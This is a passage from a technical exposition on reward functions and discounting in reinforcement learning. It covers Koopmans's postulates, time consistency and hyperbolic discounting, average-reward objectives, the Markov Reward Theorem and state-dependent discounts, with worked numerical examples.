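- No complementarity: preferences between first steps do not depend on the rest of the programme, and preferences between continuations do not depend on the first step. This rules out the earlier example in which the discount varied with the type of step.
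- Stationarity: the same condition as in Russell and Norvig's textbook.
- Boundedness: there is a best programme and a worst one.

Koopmans proved that these postulates imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. Suppose a programme's value is a sum over its steps. By sensitivity, an improvement in one step adds something to the total. If later steps counted as much as earlier ones, the same improvement at every step would add an unlimited amount, which boundedness forbids. Impatience therefore follows from wanting to rank all endless programmes while letting every step count, even if nobody has a taste for getting things early. HET Website points out that sensitivity also matters ethically when the steps are generations, because without it a planner could starve the first generation for a tiny but permanent gain to all the others.

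The five postulates do not yet imply a discounted sum. Van Hasselt and colleagues study non-linear Bellman equations, in which the value of a state need not be the next reward plus a fixed fraction of the next value. In one of their examples, with a particular choice of parameters, the utility of a sequence with non-negative rewards is

U(first, rest) = r + √(U(rest) + 1) − 1.

If the rewards have an upper limit, this utility satisfies all five postulates. Now compare two ways to begin a sequence, 1, 0 and 0, 4, with zeros from the fourth step on:

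| First two steps | Third step 0 | Third step 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0, 4 | 1.24 | 1.83 |

The agent prefers the reward sequence 0, 4 to 1, 0 when nothing follows, but prefers 1, 0 when a reward of 15 follows. No discounted sum can represent both preferences, as in the example with the varying discount.

Initial-tradeoff independence rules out such reversals by requiring that the ranking of the first two steps not depend on what comes after them. Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that preferences can be represented by a discounted sum exactly when they satisfy this condition, stationarity and some technical conditions. The preferences then determine γ uniquely and the utility of each kind of step up to a choice of zero and unit. Initial-tradeoff independence supplies the separability missing from Russell and Norvig's argument from stationarity alone. Bleichrodt and colleagues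 also replace Koopmans's boundedness condition, which was stricter than necessary, with the condition that the sufficiently remote future has little effect on preferences.

Koopmans's postulates concern only sequences that the agent gets for certain. Epstein (1983) extended them to uncertain outcomes.

### Why a constant discount keeps plans consistent

A different argument for a constant γ is that an agent should be able to keep to its own plans. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties of preferences between payments on different dates:

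- Stationarity: at any given moment, the ranking of two payments depends on the gap between their dates and not on how far away they are.
- Time invariance: only the delay from the present matters, so a person ranks "now or in a week" in the same way in January and in June.
- Time consistency: the ranking of two payments on fixed dates does not change as the dates approach.

Any two of these properties imply the third. Someone whose preferences are time invariant but not stationary will therefore make plans and later want to break them.

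Hyperbolic discounting is the standard example. A reward R after a delay of t has the weight R/(1 + kt), so its weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe people who prefer $1 now to $2 in a week, but $2 in 20 weeks to $1 in 19. With k = 2 per week, the second choice looks like this as time passes:

| Date of the choice | $1 in week 19 | $2 in week 20 | Preferred |
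|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | 0.026 | 0.049 | $2 |
| Week 18 | 0.33 | 0.40 | $2 |
| Week 19 | 1.00 | 0.67 | $1 |

For 19 weeks the person plans to wait for the $2, but then takes the $1. A person with a constant γ would always value the $2 at 2γ times the $1, and so would prefer the same payment in every row.

Strotz proved that only a constant γ avoids this problem if the weight of a reward depends on its delay. Let d(n) be the weight of a reward n steps away, with d(0) = 1. Today, the weight of a reward n + 1 steps away relative to one n steps away is d(n + 1)/d(n). One step later, both rewards are one step closer, and the ratio is d(n)/d(n − 1). The preference between them is sure to stay the same, whatever their sizes, only if these ratios are equal. All of the ratios must then equal d(1), so d(n) = d(1)ⁿ. Since d(1) could be 1, consistency supports discounting at a constant rate but gives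 no reason to discount at all.

Strotz thought most people overvalue the near future and have to learn to plan consistently. People who know they will be tempted can commit themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. Otherwise, they can choose the best plan among those they will follow.

Weights can also depend on the calendar date. In Strotz's example, someone gives extra weight to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday. That weight does not change as the day approaches, so the plan is consistent even though the preferences are not stationary.

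Uncertainty about when the process will end can have a similar effect. Suppose the agent does not know γ, the chance of continuing after each step, and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its chance of surviving n steps is then the average of γⁿ, which is 1/(1 + n). This is a hyperbolic discount with k = 1, but the agent keeps to its plans because the relative weights of future steps stay the same as it survives. Seen from the start, step 20 has 20/21 of the weight of step 19. Surviving to step 19 is evidence that the chance of continuing is high, so an agent that gets there gives itself a 20/21 chance of reaching step 20. Halevy mentions implicit risk of this kind as one reason preferences can be time consistent without being stationary.

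Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, argues that Halevy's definitions tacitly assume that preferences about one date don't depend on what happens on others, although Halevy says he imposes no such restriction. Suppose that you like an occasional glass of wine but not on consecutive days. You had none yesterday, so you want wine today. You know that you will have some in nine days, so you don't want any in ten. These preferences violate stationarity, but you will still agree with the plan when the tenth day comes. They also violate Halevy's time invariance, because its definition leaves out what you drank the day before. The objection succeeds for preferences like these. For a reinforcement learning agent, the usual remedy is to record in the state whether there was wine the day before.

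### What people actually choose

Halevy also tested the three properties on economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students chose between a payment now and a slightly different one a week later, and faced the same choice for payments about a month away. When that time came, they chose again. More than half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of these made stationary choices. About half of the time-inconsistent students had stationary preferences. A reversal in answers given on a single day is therefore weak evidence that someone will abandon a plan, though experimenters usually draw that conclusion from it.

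The broader evidence suggests that the discounted sum describes people poorly. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reviewed three decades of research and found many patterns that conflict with the model, and "spectacular variation" in estimated discount rates across studies. They stress that researchers need to separate time preference from other motives. Pitis quotes their verdict that the model has "little empirical support", but replies that it can still be a standard for rational choice, since people often violate such standards.

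This reply is reasonable when a designer chooses what an agent should want. It is less useful when the designer infers rewards from people's behaviour, because a mistake about how people discount then leads to a mistake about their rewards. The reply also needs an argument that rational preferences must have a constant γ. The argument from consistency assumes that weights depend only on delay, and Pitis rejects a fixed discount as a general requirement of rationality.

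Van Hasselt and colleagues look for learning rules that fit human and animal choices better. One existing rule replaces the sum inside the Bellman equation with

(r + v′)/(1 + kv′),

where v′ is the value of the next state. A single reward of 1 after t further steps then has a value of 1/(1 + kt), the hyperbolic formula. They also prove that a constant γ can match hyperbolic comparisons between a fixed immediate reward and a later one, if the designer first transforms the rewards exponentially.

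However, neither method can produce the reversal between $1 and $2. Adding a step with no reward in front of two sequences applies the same increasing function to both values, so their order stays the same. Every Bellman equation in which a higher next value means a higher present value has this property when outcomes are certain. A true reversal requires preferences that change as the agent moves through time. The exponential transformation also has the same problem as Samuelson's model, because comparing one immediate payment with one delayed payment cannot separate the discount from the utility of the payments.

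### The case for average reward

Some tasks, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre, have no natural end. For these tasks, *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) recommends maximising the average reward per step instead of a discounted return.

Their argument starts from the usual definition of an optimal policy, which must have the highest value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action separately in each state. In large tasks it cannot, because it has to use function approximation, in which a formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, determines its actions. Suppose the available policies all take the same action in two similar corridors, and the exit is on the left in the first and on the right in the second. A policy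 that turns left has a higher value than one that turns right in the first corridor, but a lower value in the second. The definition does not rank these two policies, so there may be no best policy among those available.

To compare all policies, the designer has to combine the values of different states into one number. Naik and colleagues consider weighting each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. The expected reward at every step is then the policy's average reward, so the weighted value equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ. For any fixed γ, the policy with the highest weighted value is the one with the highest average reward.

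In the workshop, for example, the policy of repairing a worn machine keeps it in good order five-sixths of the time. The weighted value of this policy is about 21.7 at γ = 0.9 and about 4.33 at γ = 0.5. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 2.17 in both cases, which is the average reward found earlier. Yet an agent with γ = 0.5 that picks the action with the highest discounted value in each state will not repair the machine, and its average reward falls to 1. Common learning algorithms choose actions in this way, so γ affects which policy they learn.

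A high enough γ would fix this, because above a critical value the best discounted policy also has the highest average reward. In the workshop, the critical value is about 0.68, but in general it depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent does not know in advance. Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms for learning discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1.

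*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) renews the case for average reward and identifies small action gaps as another danger. An action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. With a worn machine, the values of repairing now and repairing one step later differ by 0.8 out of 18 at γ = 0.9, but by only 1.1 out of 213 at γ = 0.99. An approximation therefore needs a much smaller relative error to pick the right action at the higher γ.

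One defence of discounting is that a designer can rank policies by their discounted return from the starting state, which gives every policy a single number, even with function approximation. Naik and colleagues accept that this is possible but object that it gives too much weight to the beginning of a process that never ends. Their objection is fair if γ is only a technical aid, but not if the designer is actually impatient or the process may actually end, because early steps then deserve more weight. Van Hasselt and colleagues' practical defence also holds, since a discounted policy can be easier to learn and still do well on the true objective. Even Naik and colleagues accept that discounting may be useful inside an algorithm that maximises average reward.

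The average also violates Koopmans's sensitivity postulate. A policy that leaves the workshop idle for its first million steps has the same average as one that starts work immediately. If the workshop had a 10% chance of closing after every step, the first policy would almost certainly earn nothing.

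## When preferences over whole histories can be split into step-by-step rewards

If an agent's preferences between lotteries over finite histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every finite history h has a utility u(h). Bowling and colleagues point out that rewards then always exist, as long as they may depend on everything that has happened so far. Let h·t be the history h followed by one more step t. The reward for t after h is the change in utility:

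r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history because the intermediate terms cancel. Suppose a two-step history has a utility of 4, and the empty history, in which nothing happens, has a utility of 0. If the history that stops after the first step has a utility of 3, the two steps have rewards of 3 and 1. If that shorter history has a utility of 1, the rewards are 1 and 3. How much the agent values stopping after the first step therefore determines how the 4 is divided between the steps.

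Such a reward can depend on the entire history. With ten kinds of step there are ten billion ten-step histories, and each can have its own utility. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the four axioms alone guarantee only that some function from histories to numbers exists. An agent would generally need a complete memory of its past to compute the rewards. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, requires a further condition on preferences.

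### Ignoring the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from a Markov decision process without its reward function. A step t is a transition (s, a, s′), and in a history each step begins in the state where the previous one ended. Their condition is memorylessness. For every history τ that ends in a state s, and all lotteries L and M over histories that start from s:

τ·L ≿ τ·M if and only if L ≿ M

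Here τ·L is the lottery L with τ put in front of every history. An agent with memoryless preferences can ignore how it reached a state when it compares what might happen next.

Memorylessness is like stationarity but much stronger, because it also applies to lotteries. The non-linear utility from van Hasselt and colleagues, U(first, rest) = r + √(U(rest) + 1) − 1, is stationary. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of this U and must choose between a certain reward of 7 and an even chance of 15 or nothing. It gambles, because the gamble's expected value is 7.5. If a step with a reward of 0 comes first, the certain 7 is worth √8 − 1 ≈ 1.83 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × (√16 − 1) = 1.5, so the agent refuses the gamble. Memorylessness rules this out, because the earlier step has changed the agent's attitude to risk.

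Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that preferences satisfy memorylessness and the four axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) for each transition such that the empty history has a utility of 0 and

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) × u(τ).

The proof from preferences to rewards has four steps:

1. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the preferences have a utility function u. Its zero is arbitrary, so we can set the utility of the empty history to 0.
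2. Take a transition t that ends in s′. For every lottery L that starts from s′, let v(L) = u(t·L), the utility of L with t in front.
3. By memorylessness, u and v rank these lotteries in the same way. Both also average over probabilities, so they are two utility functions for the same preferences.
4. Such functions are unique up to positive affine transformation. There must then be a number r(t) and a positive number m(t) for which v(L) = r(t) + m(t) × u(L).

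Conversely, every utility of this form is memoryless, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant never changes an order. The fourth step fails for preferences between sequences that involve no uncertainty. There, v could be any increasing function of u, so stationarity allows non-linear formulas.

Applying the formula repeatedly gives the utility of a longer history:

u(t₁, t₂, t₃) = r(t₁) + m(t₁) × r(t₂) + m(t₁) × m(t₂) × r(t₃)

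Two numbers for each transition thus replace one number for each history. The best policy also need not depend on the past, because the multipliers collected so far are positive and scale all future options alike. Pitis had earlier derived a similar formula from a longer list of axioms. But memorylessness does not guarantee a sum with a constant discount factor. The utility that refuted Russell and Norvig's claim about stationarity can be written with two numbers per transition, yet its discounts for steps 0, 1 and 2 are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9.

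### When the multiplier is 1

To obtain a plain sum of rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be histories that end in s, L and M lotteries that start from s, N and K any lotteries, and p any probability. Then

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

if and only if the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁.

Suppose a coin toss gives an agent τ₁ followed by L or M on heads, and N or K on tails. The agent must choose between L with N and M with K, so it compares the difference in utility between L and M after τ₁ with the difference between N and K. If the difference between L and M were larger after τ₁ than after τ₂, then for some N and K the agent would choose differently when τ₂ replaced τ₁. Additivity rules this out, so the difference must be the same after every beginning, including an empty one. This sets every multiplier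 to 1, so u(t·τ) = r(t) + u(τ).

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that additivity is hard to interpret. They mention an alternative condition from Richard Meyer (1976), which gives the same result when combined with memorylessness. It requires an agent not to care which beginnings go with which endings, as long as each beginning and each ending keeps its probability. Suppose an evening consists of a dinner and then a concert, each of which can be good or bad. One lottery gives an even chance of both being good or both being bad. Another gives an even chance of only the dinner being good or only the concert being good. In both lotteries, the dinner and the concert each have a 50% chance of being good, so an agent with additive utility is indifferent between them. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a wholly bad evening would prefer the second lottery, and no sum of a reward for the dinner and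 a reward for the concert can represent that preference.

Multiattribute utility theory has a similar condition, additive independence. But its theorems require that any level of one feature can occur with any level of another. Most combinations of transitions are impossible because each transition has to start where the last one ended, so Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh needed stronger axioms.

A plain sum of rewards has no discount, but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that an extra chance of ending after each step can act as one, as it did for the patient workshop owner.

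### When only the destination matters

In chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, only the final result counts, while in gymnastics and diving the whole performance does. For aims of the former kind, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh introduce path-obliviousness. It resembles additivity, but lets us replace entire histories inside a lottery, including their starting states, as long as the probabilities of the final states stay the same. The utility of a history from s to s′ is then

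u(τ) = φ(s′) − φ(s),

where φ (phi) is a function of the state called a potential. To construct it, we choose a state from which the agent can reach all others and give it a potential of 0. The potential of any other state is the utility of a history that leads there. All such histories have the same utility, so it doesn't matter which one we use.

The reward for a single step is then the progress it makes. For a climber who cares only about altitude, a step that gains three metres has a reward of 3, one that loses three metres has −3, and a round trip adds up to 0. Few aims are this simple. The workshop owner, for example, cares about earnings along the way. Running a good machine until it wears out and then repairing it is also a round trip, but if the machine wears out after one run, the rewards are 3 for the run and −2 for the repair, which add up to 1.

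### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues assume less about the environment, which need not be Markov. The agent receives observations from it, and each step consists of one observation and the agent's action. The preferences cover lotteries over all finite sequences of these steps, including any that the environment cannot produce.

Their new axiom uses the fact that choices between lotteries can reveal the relative sizes of preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B by α times as much as it prefers C to D. In terms of utilities, u(A) − u(B) = α × [u(C) − u(D)]. Rearranging this equation and dividing by 1 + α turns it into an indifference between two lotteries:

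1/(1 + α) A + α/(1 + α) D ∼ 1/(1 + α) B + α/(1 + α) C

Temporal γ-indifference applies this to the effect of putting a step t first. There is a discount function γ, which gives each step a number from 0 to 1, such that for all lotteries A and B:

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

The difference in utility between t·A and t·B is γ(t) times the difference between A and B. If γ(t) = 1, both options give an even chance of A or B, with t delaying one of them, and the agent does not care which one is delayed. If γ(t) = 0.9 and the chances are still even, the agent would rather delay the worse history. It is indifferent again when the odds are 10 to 9 in favour of the delayed history.

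By the Markov Reward Theorem, preferences satisfy this axiom and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if there is a reward function r for which the empty history has a utility of 0 and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

is a utility function for them. To derive the formula, let A be the history h, let B be the empty history, and define r(t) as u(t), the utility of t alone. Multiplying both sides of the axiom by 1 + γ(t) then gives the formula directly.

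The proof is short because the axiom is almost the same formula, written with lotteries. Anyone who doubts that utility has this form has equal reason to doubt the axiom. Memorylessness is easier to judge on its own, and Bowling and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the axiom if γ(t) may also exceed 1. They also prove that temporal γ-indifference with γ(t) = 1 for every t is equivalent to additivity.

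The equivalence with memorylessness fails when γ(t) = 0. Such a step ends an episode, so the agent is indifferent between t·A and t·B even if it prefers A to B. Memorylessness rules out this indifference, and the proof by Bowling and colleagues assumes that γ(t) is positive. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) covers this case by restating memorylessness so that each step must either preserve all preferences about what follows or make the agent indifferent to it.

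The upper limit of 1 on the multiplier also needs a reason. Pitis reports that both Meyer and Epstein (1983, *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*) derived it from the assumption that utilities are bounded. If a step had a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1.1, putting it n times in front of a history with a utility of 1 would give a utility of 1.1ⁿ, which grows without limit. Pitis replies that such repetition may be impossible, since a chess player, for example, cannot keep repeating the same opening move, and that an agent need not have preferences about impossible histories.

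### From finite histories to policies

Both theorems are about finite histories, but a policy may run forever. Bowling and colleagues therefore also assume that an agent weakly prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, it always weakly prefers the lottery over histories that the first policy has produced so far. For example, with no discount, a policy with a reward of −5 at the first step and 1 at every later step has a total of n − 6 after n steps. From the sixth step onwards, this is at least as good as doing nothing, which has a total of 0, so the agent prefers the policy.

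This assumption also covers average reward, since a policy with a higher average eventually has a higher total. Unlike average reward, it ranks starting work in the workshop at once above leaving the workshop idle for the first million steps, because the idle policy never makes up the lost earnings.

But some policies remain unranked. With rewards of 1, −2, 2, −2, 2 and so on, the total alternates between 1 and −1 forever, so the agent can't rank this policy against doing nothing. Its preferences are complete over finite histories but not over policies. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an endless history as the limit of the utilities of its beginnings, so they have to assume that this limit exists, which it doesn't here. At γ = 0.9 the problem disappears, because the discounted total converges to about 0.05.

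In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) call the assumption about policies natural but "just one choice". Abel also co-authored the Markov Reward Theorem. Changing the assumption would change which policies the agent prefers but not the rewards, which depend only on its preferences about finite histories.

### Discounts that vary from step to step

The theorem allows a different discount for every kind of step. Bowling and colleagues take this idea from White's *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced it for practical reasons. In White's return, each reward is multiplied by the discounts of all the steps before it.

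White uses a discount of 0 to mark the end of an episode in a chain of three states, where every step has a reward of −1. Going right from the third state completes the task and takes the agent back to the first. If this transition has a discount of 0 and all others have 1, the return is minus the number of steps needed to finish, and the agent can start again without a special final state. If the discount depended only on the state the agent enters, setting it to 0 for the first state would also end the episode when the agent walks left from the second state. Walking left from there would then have a higher return (−1) than finishing the task (−2).

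White also simulated a taxi that has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Most steps carry a penalty of 1, turning carries a slightly larger one, and the extra penalty for turning doubles with the passenger on board. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi made fewer turns on the way to the passenger but then faced the wrong way, and its total reward was −8. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it found the best route, with a total reward of −7.7.

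Under the theorem, a discount of 0.1 would mean that the agent cares only a tenth as much about everything after the pickup. But White's aim was to divide the task into parts that are easier to learn, and the better route was still the one with the better undiscounted total. A varying discount, like a constant one, can therefore be a technical aid. It is evidence about preferences only if someone has derived it from them. Many researchers use a single γ throughout, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines the practical consequences of the theorems in that setting.

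### What the reward at a single step measures

If nothing follows t, the formula reduces to r(t) = u(t) − u(empty history). The reward for a step is therefore the utility of a history that consists of that step alone, measured from the history in which nothing happens. The discount γ(t) is the factor by which the step shrinks later differences:

γ(t) = [u(t·A) − u(t·B)] / [u(A) − u(B)]

This gives a meaning to Russell and Norvig's reward of −0.04 for an ordinary step. If reaching the good exit has a reward of 1, the agent is indifferent between nothing and a lottery with a 3.8% chance of the exit and a 96.2% chance of one ordinary step. A designer who would accept the lottery at a 2% chance of the exit should make the step reward about −0.02 instead.

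It also explains why rewards have a fixed zero, although utilities do not. A step has a reward of 0 when taking it is exactly as good as taking no step. Under the theorem, we can multiply all rewards by the same positive number, but we can't add a constant to them. In the grid, adding 0.05 to the reward for every ordinary square changes the best policy because it makes an ordinary step better than no step instead of worse.

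Abel and Ho compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning apart from the preferences it represents. If one step has a reward of 7 and another has a reward of 10, the 7 means that the agent is indifferent between the first step for certain and a 70% chance of the second, with nothing otherwise.

If discounts vary, a step affects the total value through its discount as well as its reward. In the example with steps 0, 1 and 2, step 1 has a higher reward than step 0 but is a worse start to a run of 2s, because it discounts everything after it more heavily. The difference between two steps' rewards measures how much better one step is than the other only if nothing of value follows or both steps have the same discount.

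### Working out rewards from choices

Suppose there are two kinds of step, x and y, and the agent prefers x alone to nothing. The unit is arbitrary, so we can set r(x) = 1. We then look for probabilities at which the agent is indifferent between a certain history and a lottery that otherwise gives nothing:

| Certain history | Equally good lottery | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 40% chance of x | r(y) = 0.4 × 1 | r(y) = 0.4 |
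| x | 73.5% chance of x, then y | 1 = 0.735 × (1 + γ(x) × 0.4) | γ(x) ≈ 0.9 |
| x | 83.3% chance of y, then x | 1 = 0.833 × (0.4 + γ(y) × 1) | γ(y) ≈ 0.8 |

The discounts differ, so a constant γ does not fit this agent. If γ(y) were also 0.9, the last probability would be 76.9%.

These four numbers determine the utility of every longer history. For x, y, x it is 1 + 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.8 × 1) = 2.08, and for y, x, x it is 0.4 + 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.92. The agent should therefore prefer x, y, x to y, x, x, and be indifferent between x alone and a 48% chance of x, y, x. If either prediction fails, the agent's preferences violate at least one of the axioms. An observer can therefore test whether single-step rewards exist for this agent.

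The answers have to be precise. If the agent gave 72% instead of 73.5% in the second row, γ(x) would be about 0.97, and at 75% it would be about 0.83. An endless run of x would have a utility of 36 with the first discount and 6 with the second, compared with 10 at γ(x) = 0.9. The method gives the discount a clear meaning, but few people could state their preferences accurately enough to use it for long histories.

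Bowling and colleagues turn the method into an algorithm. It sorts three kinds of history from worst to best (the empty history, each step done once and each step done twice), then searches for the probabilities at which the agent is indifferent. A step done twice has a utility of r(t) + γ(t) × r(t), so the observer can calculate γ(t) once r(t) is known. If a step's reward is 0, doing it twice is also worth 0, so the observer has to put something the agent cares about after it to find its discount. With ten kinds of step, the observer needs ten rewards and ten discounts, however long the histories are.

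The preferences often belong to a designer, while the agent only receives numbers. Bowling and colleagues suggest that the designer could send rewards that already include the discount, so that the agent only has to add them up. After x, the number for y would be 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 instead of 0.4. The number the agent receives for y would therefore depend on what came before it, even though r(y) does not.

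### Can anyone judge a history that stops?

All of this requires preferences about histories that stop at arbitrary points, and about the history in which nothing happens. Such preferences are easy to imagine when a history ends with a finished game or delivery, but harder when it ends right after a machine is repaired. The theorem gives the repair in the workshop a reward of −2 only if the owner judges it as a pure cost, as if the business closed for good right after the repair and the machine had no resale value.

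Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define an empty history for each state but treat them all as the same history. The owner must therefore be indifferent between stopping with a good machine and stopping with a worn one. If the owner cares which machine is left at the end, the utility of a one-step history measures the worth of the state it leads to as well as the step itself.

People may not be able to ignore the future even if they try. Marklund and Van Roy argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) that someone who judges part of a history will naturally consider how it might continue. For example, a chess player who cares only about winning will usually prefer a sequence of moves that captures the opponent's queen, even though the capture itself earns no reward.

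In the workshop, this habit could reverse the order of the rewards. Suppose the machine is worn, γ = 0.9, and the owner is comparing repairing it with running it. To each reward, the owner adds the discounted value of what would follow under the best policy, then subtracts the value of a worn machine, 18.14. Repairing the machine then seems to be worth −2 + 0.9 × 22.37 − 18.14, which is 0 apart from rounding. Running it seems to be worth 1 + 0.9 × 18.14 − 18.14, or about −0.8. Repairing ranks higher, although its reward is −2 and the reward for running the machine is 1.

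Marklund and Van Roy propose modelling each judgement as the sum of the rewards so far and the person's estimate of what comes next, and inferring both parts from many choices. Under their axioms, this recovers rewards that match the person's preferences even if the estimates are wrong. But one of these axioms is that some reward function represents the person's preferences about endless histories, so the other theorems are still needed to show that such a function exists.

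Pitis objects to comparing histories on their own for a different reason. If a history passes close to the edge of a cliff without a fall, it is unclear whether to judge it by what happened or by what could have happened. Pitis instead compares pairs of a starting state and a policy, which leave the outcome open, but concedes that people have no obvious way to express preferences between such pairs. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) builds on this approach and notes that one could also begin with preferences over trajectories.

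The lotteries are also hypothetical, since no real workshop offers its owner a choice between one run for certain and a 73.5% chance of two. Yet without such choices, the numbers are less precisely determined. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) points out that different rewards can express the same preferences over the histories of a decision process.

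Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh remove one of the stranger demands, that someone judge histories that start in the middle. If preferences are additive, it is enough to know the preferences between lotteries over histories that begin in a fixed starting state. The utility of a later stretch τ is then u(τ′·τ) − u(τ′), where τ′ is a history that leads from the starting state to the beginning of τ. Someone still has to judge histories that stop in the middle, such as τ′.

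### Rewards with several numbers, and states with memory

The theorems also extend to preferences that violate an axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues drop continuity, the axiom that rules out infinitely bad outcomes. A theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954 implies that each utility is then a list of numbers, and that the agent compares two lists by the first entry that differs. The proof from uniqueness still shows that the utility of a step followed by a history is a reward plus a multiple of the later utility, but the reward is now a list and the multiplier is a matrix.

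If there is a single kind of disaster that no gain can outweigh, two numbers are enough to represent an agent's preferences. The first depends only on the probability of disaster, and the second is the sum of ordinary rewards. The agent prefers a 2% risk of disaster to a 3% risk, whatever the rewards, and compares rewards only if the risks are equal. Each step still has its own reward, but that reward is a pair of numbers. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that this suits only aims that people would never trade off against each other, which may be rare.

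If memorylessness fails, the state can record more of the past, as in the exercise about the highest reward. Suppose the workshop earns a bonus for every on-time delivery that completes a run of at least three. The value of the next delivery then depends on the previous two. Pitis describes a general method for building suitable states by merging two histories if they end in the same state and the agent ranks everything that could follow them in the same way. Ten deliveries, each on time or late, give 1,024 histories, but these merge into only three groups, with a current on-time run of zero, one, or at least two deliveries. With this count in the state, each delivery has a Markov reward.

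*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the smallest memory of this kind for problems with a fixed end. Its condition for merging two histories is stricter. They must end in the same physical state, be equally good whatever plan follows, and stay equally good after any common next step. The result also covers preferences that no expected sum represents, because the formula that combines the present with the future need not be linear. How much the agent has to remember depends on its preferences. Three groups of histories are enough for the delivery bonus, but if an agent cares about every detail of its past, no two histories merge and the state has to contain the whole history.

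## Preferences that a reward on single steps cannot express

A Markov reward with a constant discount factor cannot express several kinds of preferences. Some violate one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Others satisfy all four but depend on the past or need more than one discount factor. A few are not preferences between histories. Adding memory to the state makes only some of these preferences expressible.

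### A walk along a cliff

In an example from Pitis, an agent walks along the side of a cliff forever. It can use a high, a middle or a low path. At each step it can stay on its path or jump down to the next one, but it cannot climb back up. The designer assigns these utilities:

| Start | Walk | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| High | Stay high forever | 50 |
| High | Jump down twice at once, then stay low | 70 |
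| High | Stay high for one step, then jump down twice | 60 |
| Middle | Stay in the middle forever | 0 |
| Middle | Jump down at once, then stay low | 80 |
| Middle | Stay in the middle for one step, then jump down | 70 |
| Low | Stay low forever | 100 |

No discounted sum with a constant γ can produce these numbers, although they look reasonable. Jumping down twice is worth 70, and waiting on the high path for one step first is worth 60, so a step on the high path must have a reward of 60 − 70γ. By the same reasoning, a step on the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 80γ, which is larger by 10 − 10γ. Over an endless walk, this difference adds up to (10 − 10γ)/(1 − γ), so staying in the middle forever must be worth 10 more than staying high forever, whatever γ is, but the designer considers it 50 worse. At γ = 0.9, the sums are −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high path, while the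 designer's values are 0 and 50. Changing the zero or unit of the utilities would not remove the contradiction.

The utilities imply two different discounts. On the high path, jumping down twice has a utility 20 higher than staying forever, and waiting one step halves this advantage to 10. On the middle path, waiting one step reduces the advantage of jumping from 80 to 70, a factor of 0.875. These preferences satisfy the four axioms and do not depend on the past, and they violate only the assumption that every step has the same discount.

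Pitis therefore lets the discount depend on the state and the action:

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

Here aΠ means taking action a first and then following the policy Π, and Γ (capital gamma) is a positive number. If each step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, waiting there once is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 and staying forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, as required.

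Some discounts can exceed 1. In a variant of the example, an agent that tries to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle path. Each attempt has a discount of 1.2. If the agent jumps to the low path after tripping, its utility satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. An endless walk on the high path would have infinite utility, but its probability is zero.

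### Right about the best policy, wrong about worse ones

A constant discount can still lead to the best behaviour. Pitis proves that for every γ below 1 there is exactly one reward function that gives the best policy, and any single departure from it, their true utilities:

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ × E[U\*(s′)]

U\*(s, a) is the utility of taking action a and then acting optimally, and U\*(s′) is the utility of acting optimally from the next state. Pitis calls the resulting decision process the "optimizing MDP". For the cliff at γ = 0.9, its rewards are the ones that gave −20 and −30. It correctly ranks jumping to the low path at once above everything else, but it misranks some worse policies:

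| Policy from the high path | True utility | Value in the optimizing MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Wait for one step, then jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay high forever | 50 | −30 |
| Jump to the middle and stay there | −2 | −20 |

An agent that never discovers the jump to the low path would learn to leave the high path for the middle one, and its utility would fall from 50 to −2.

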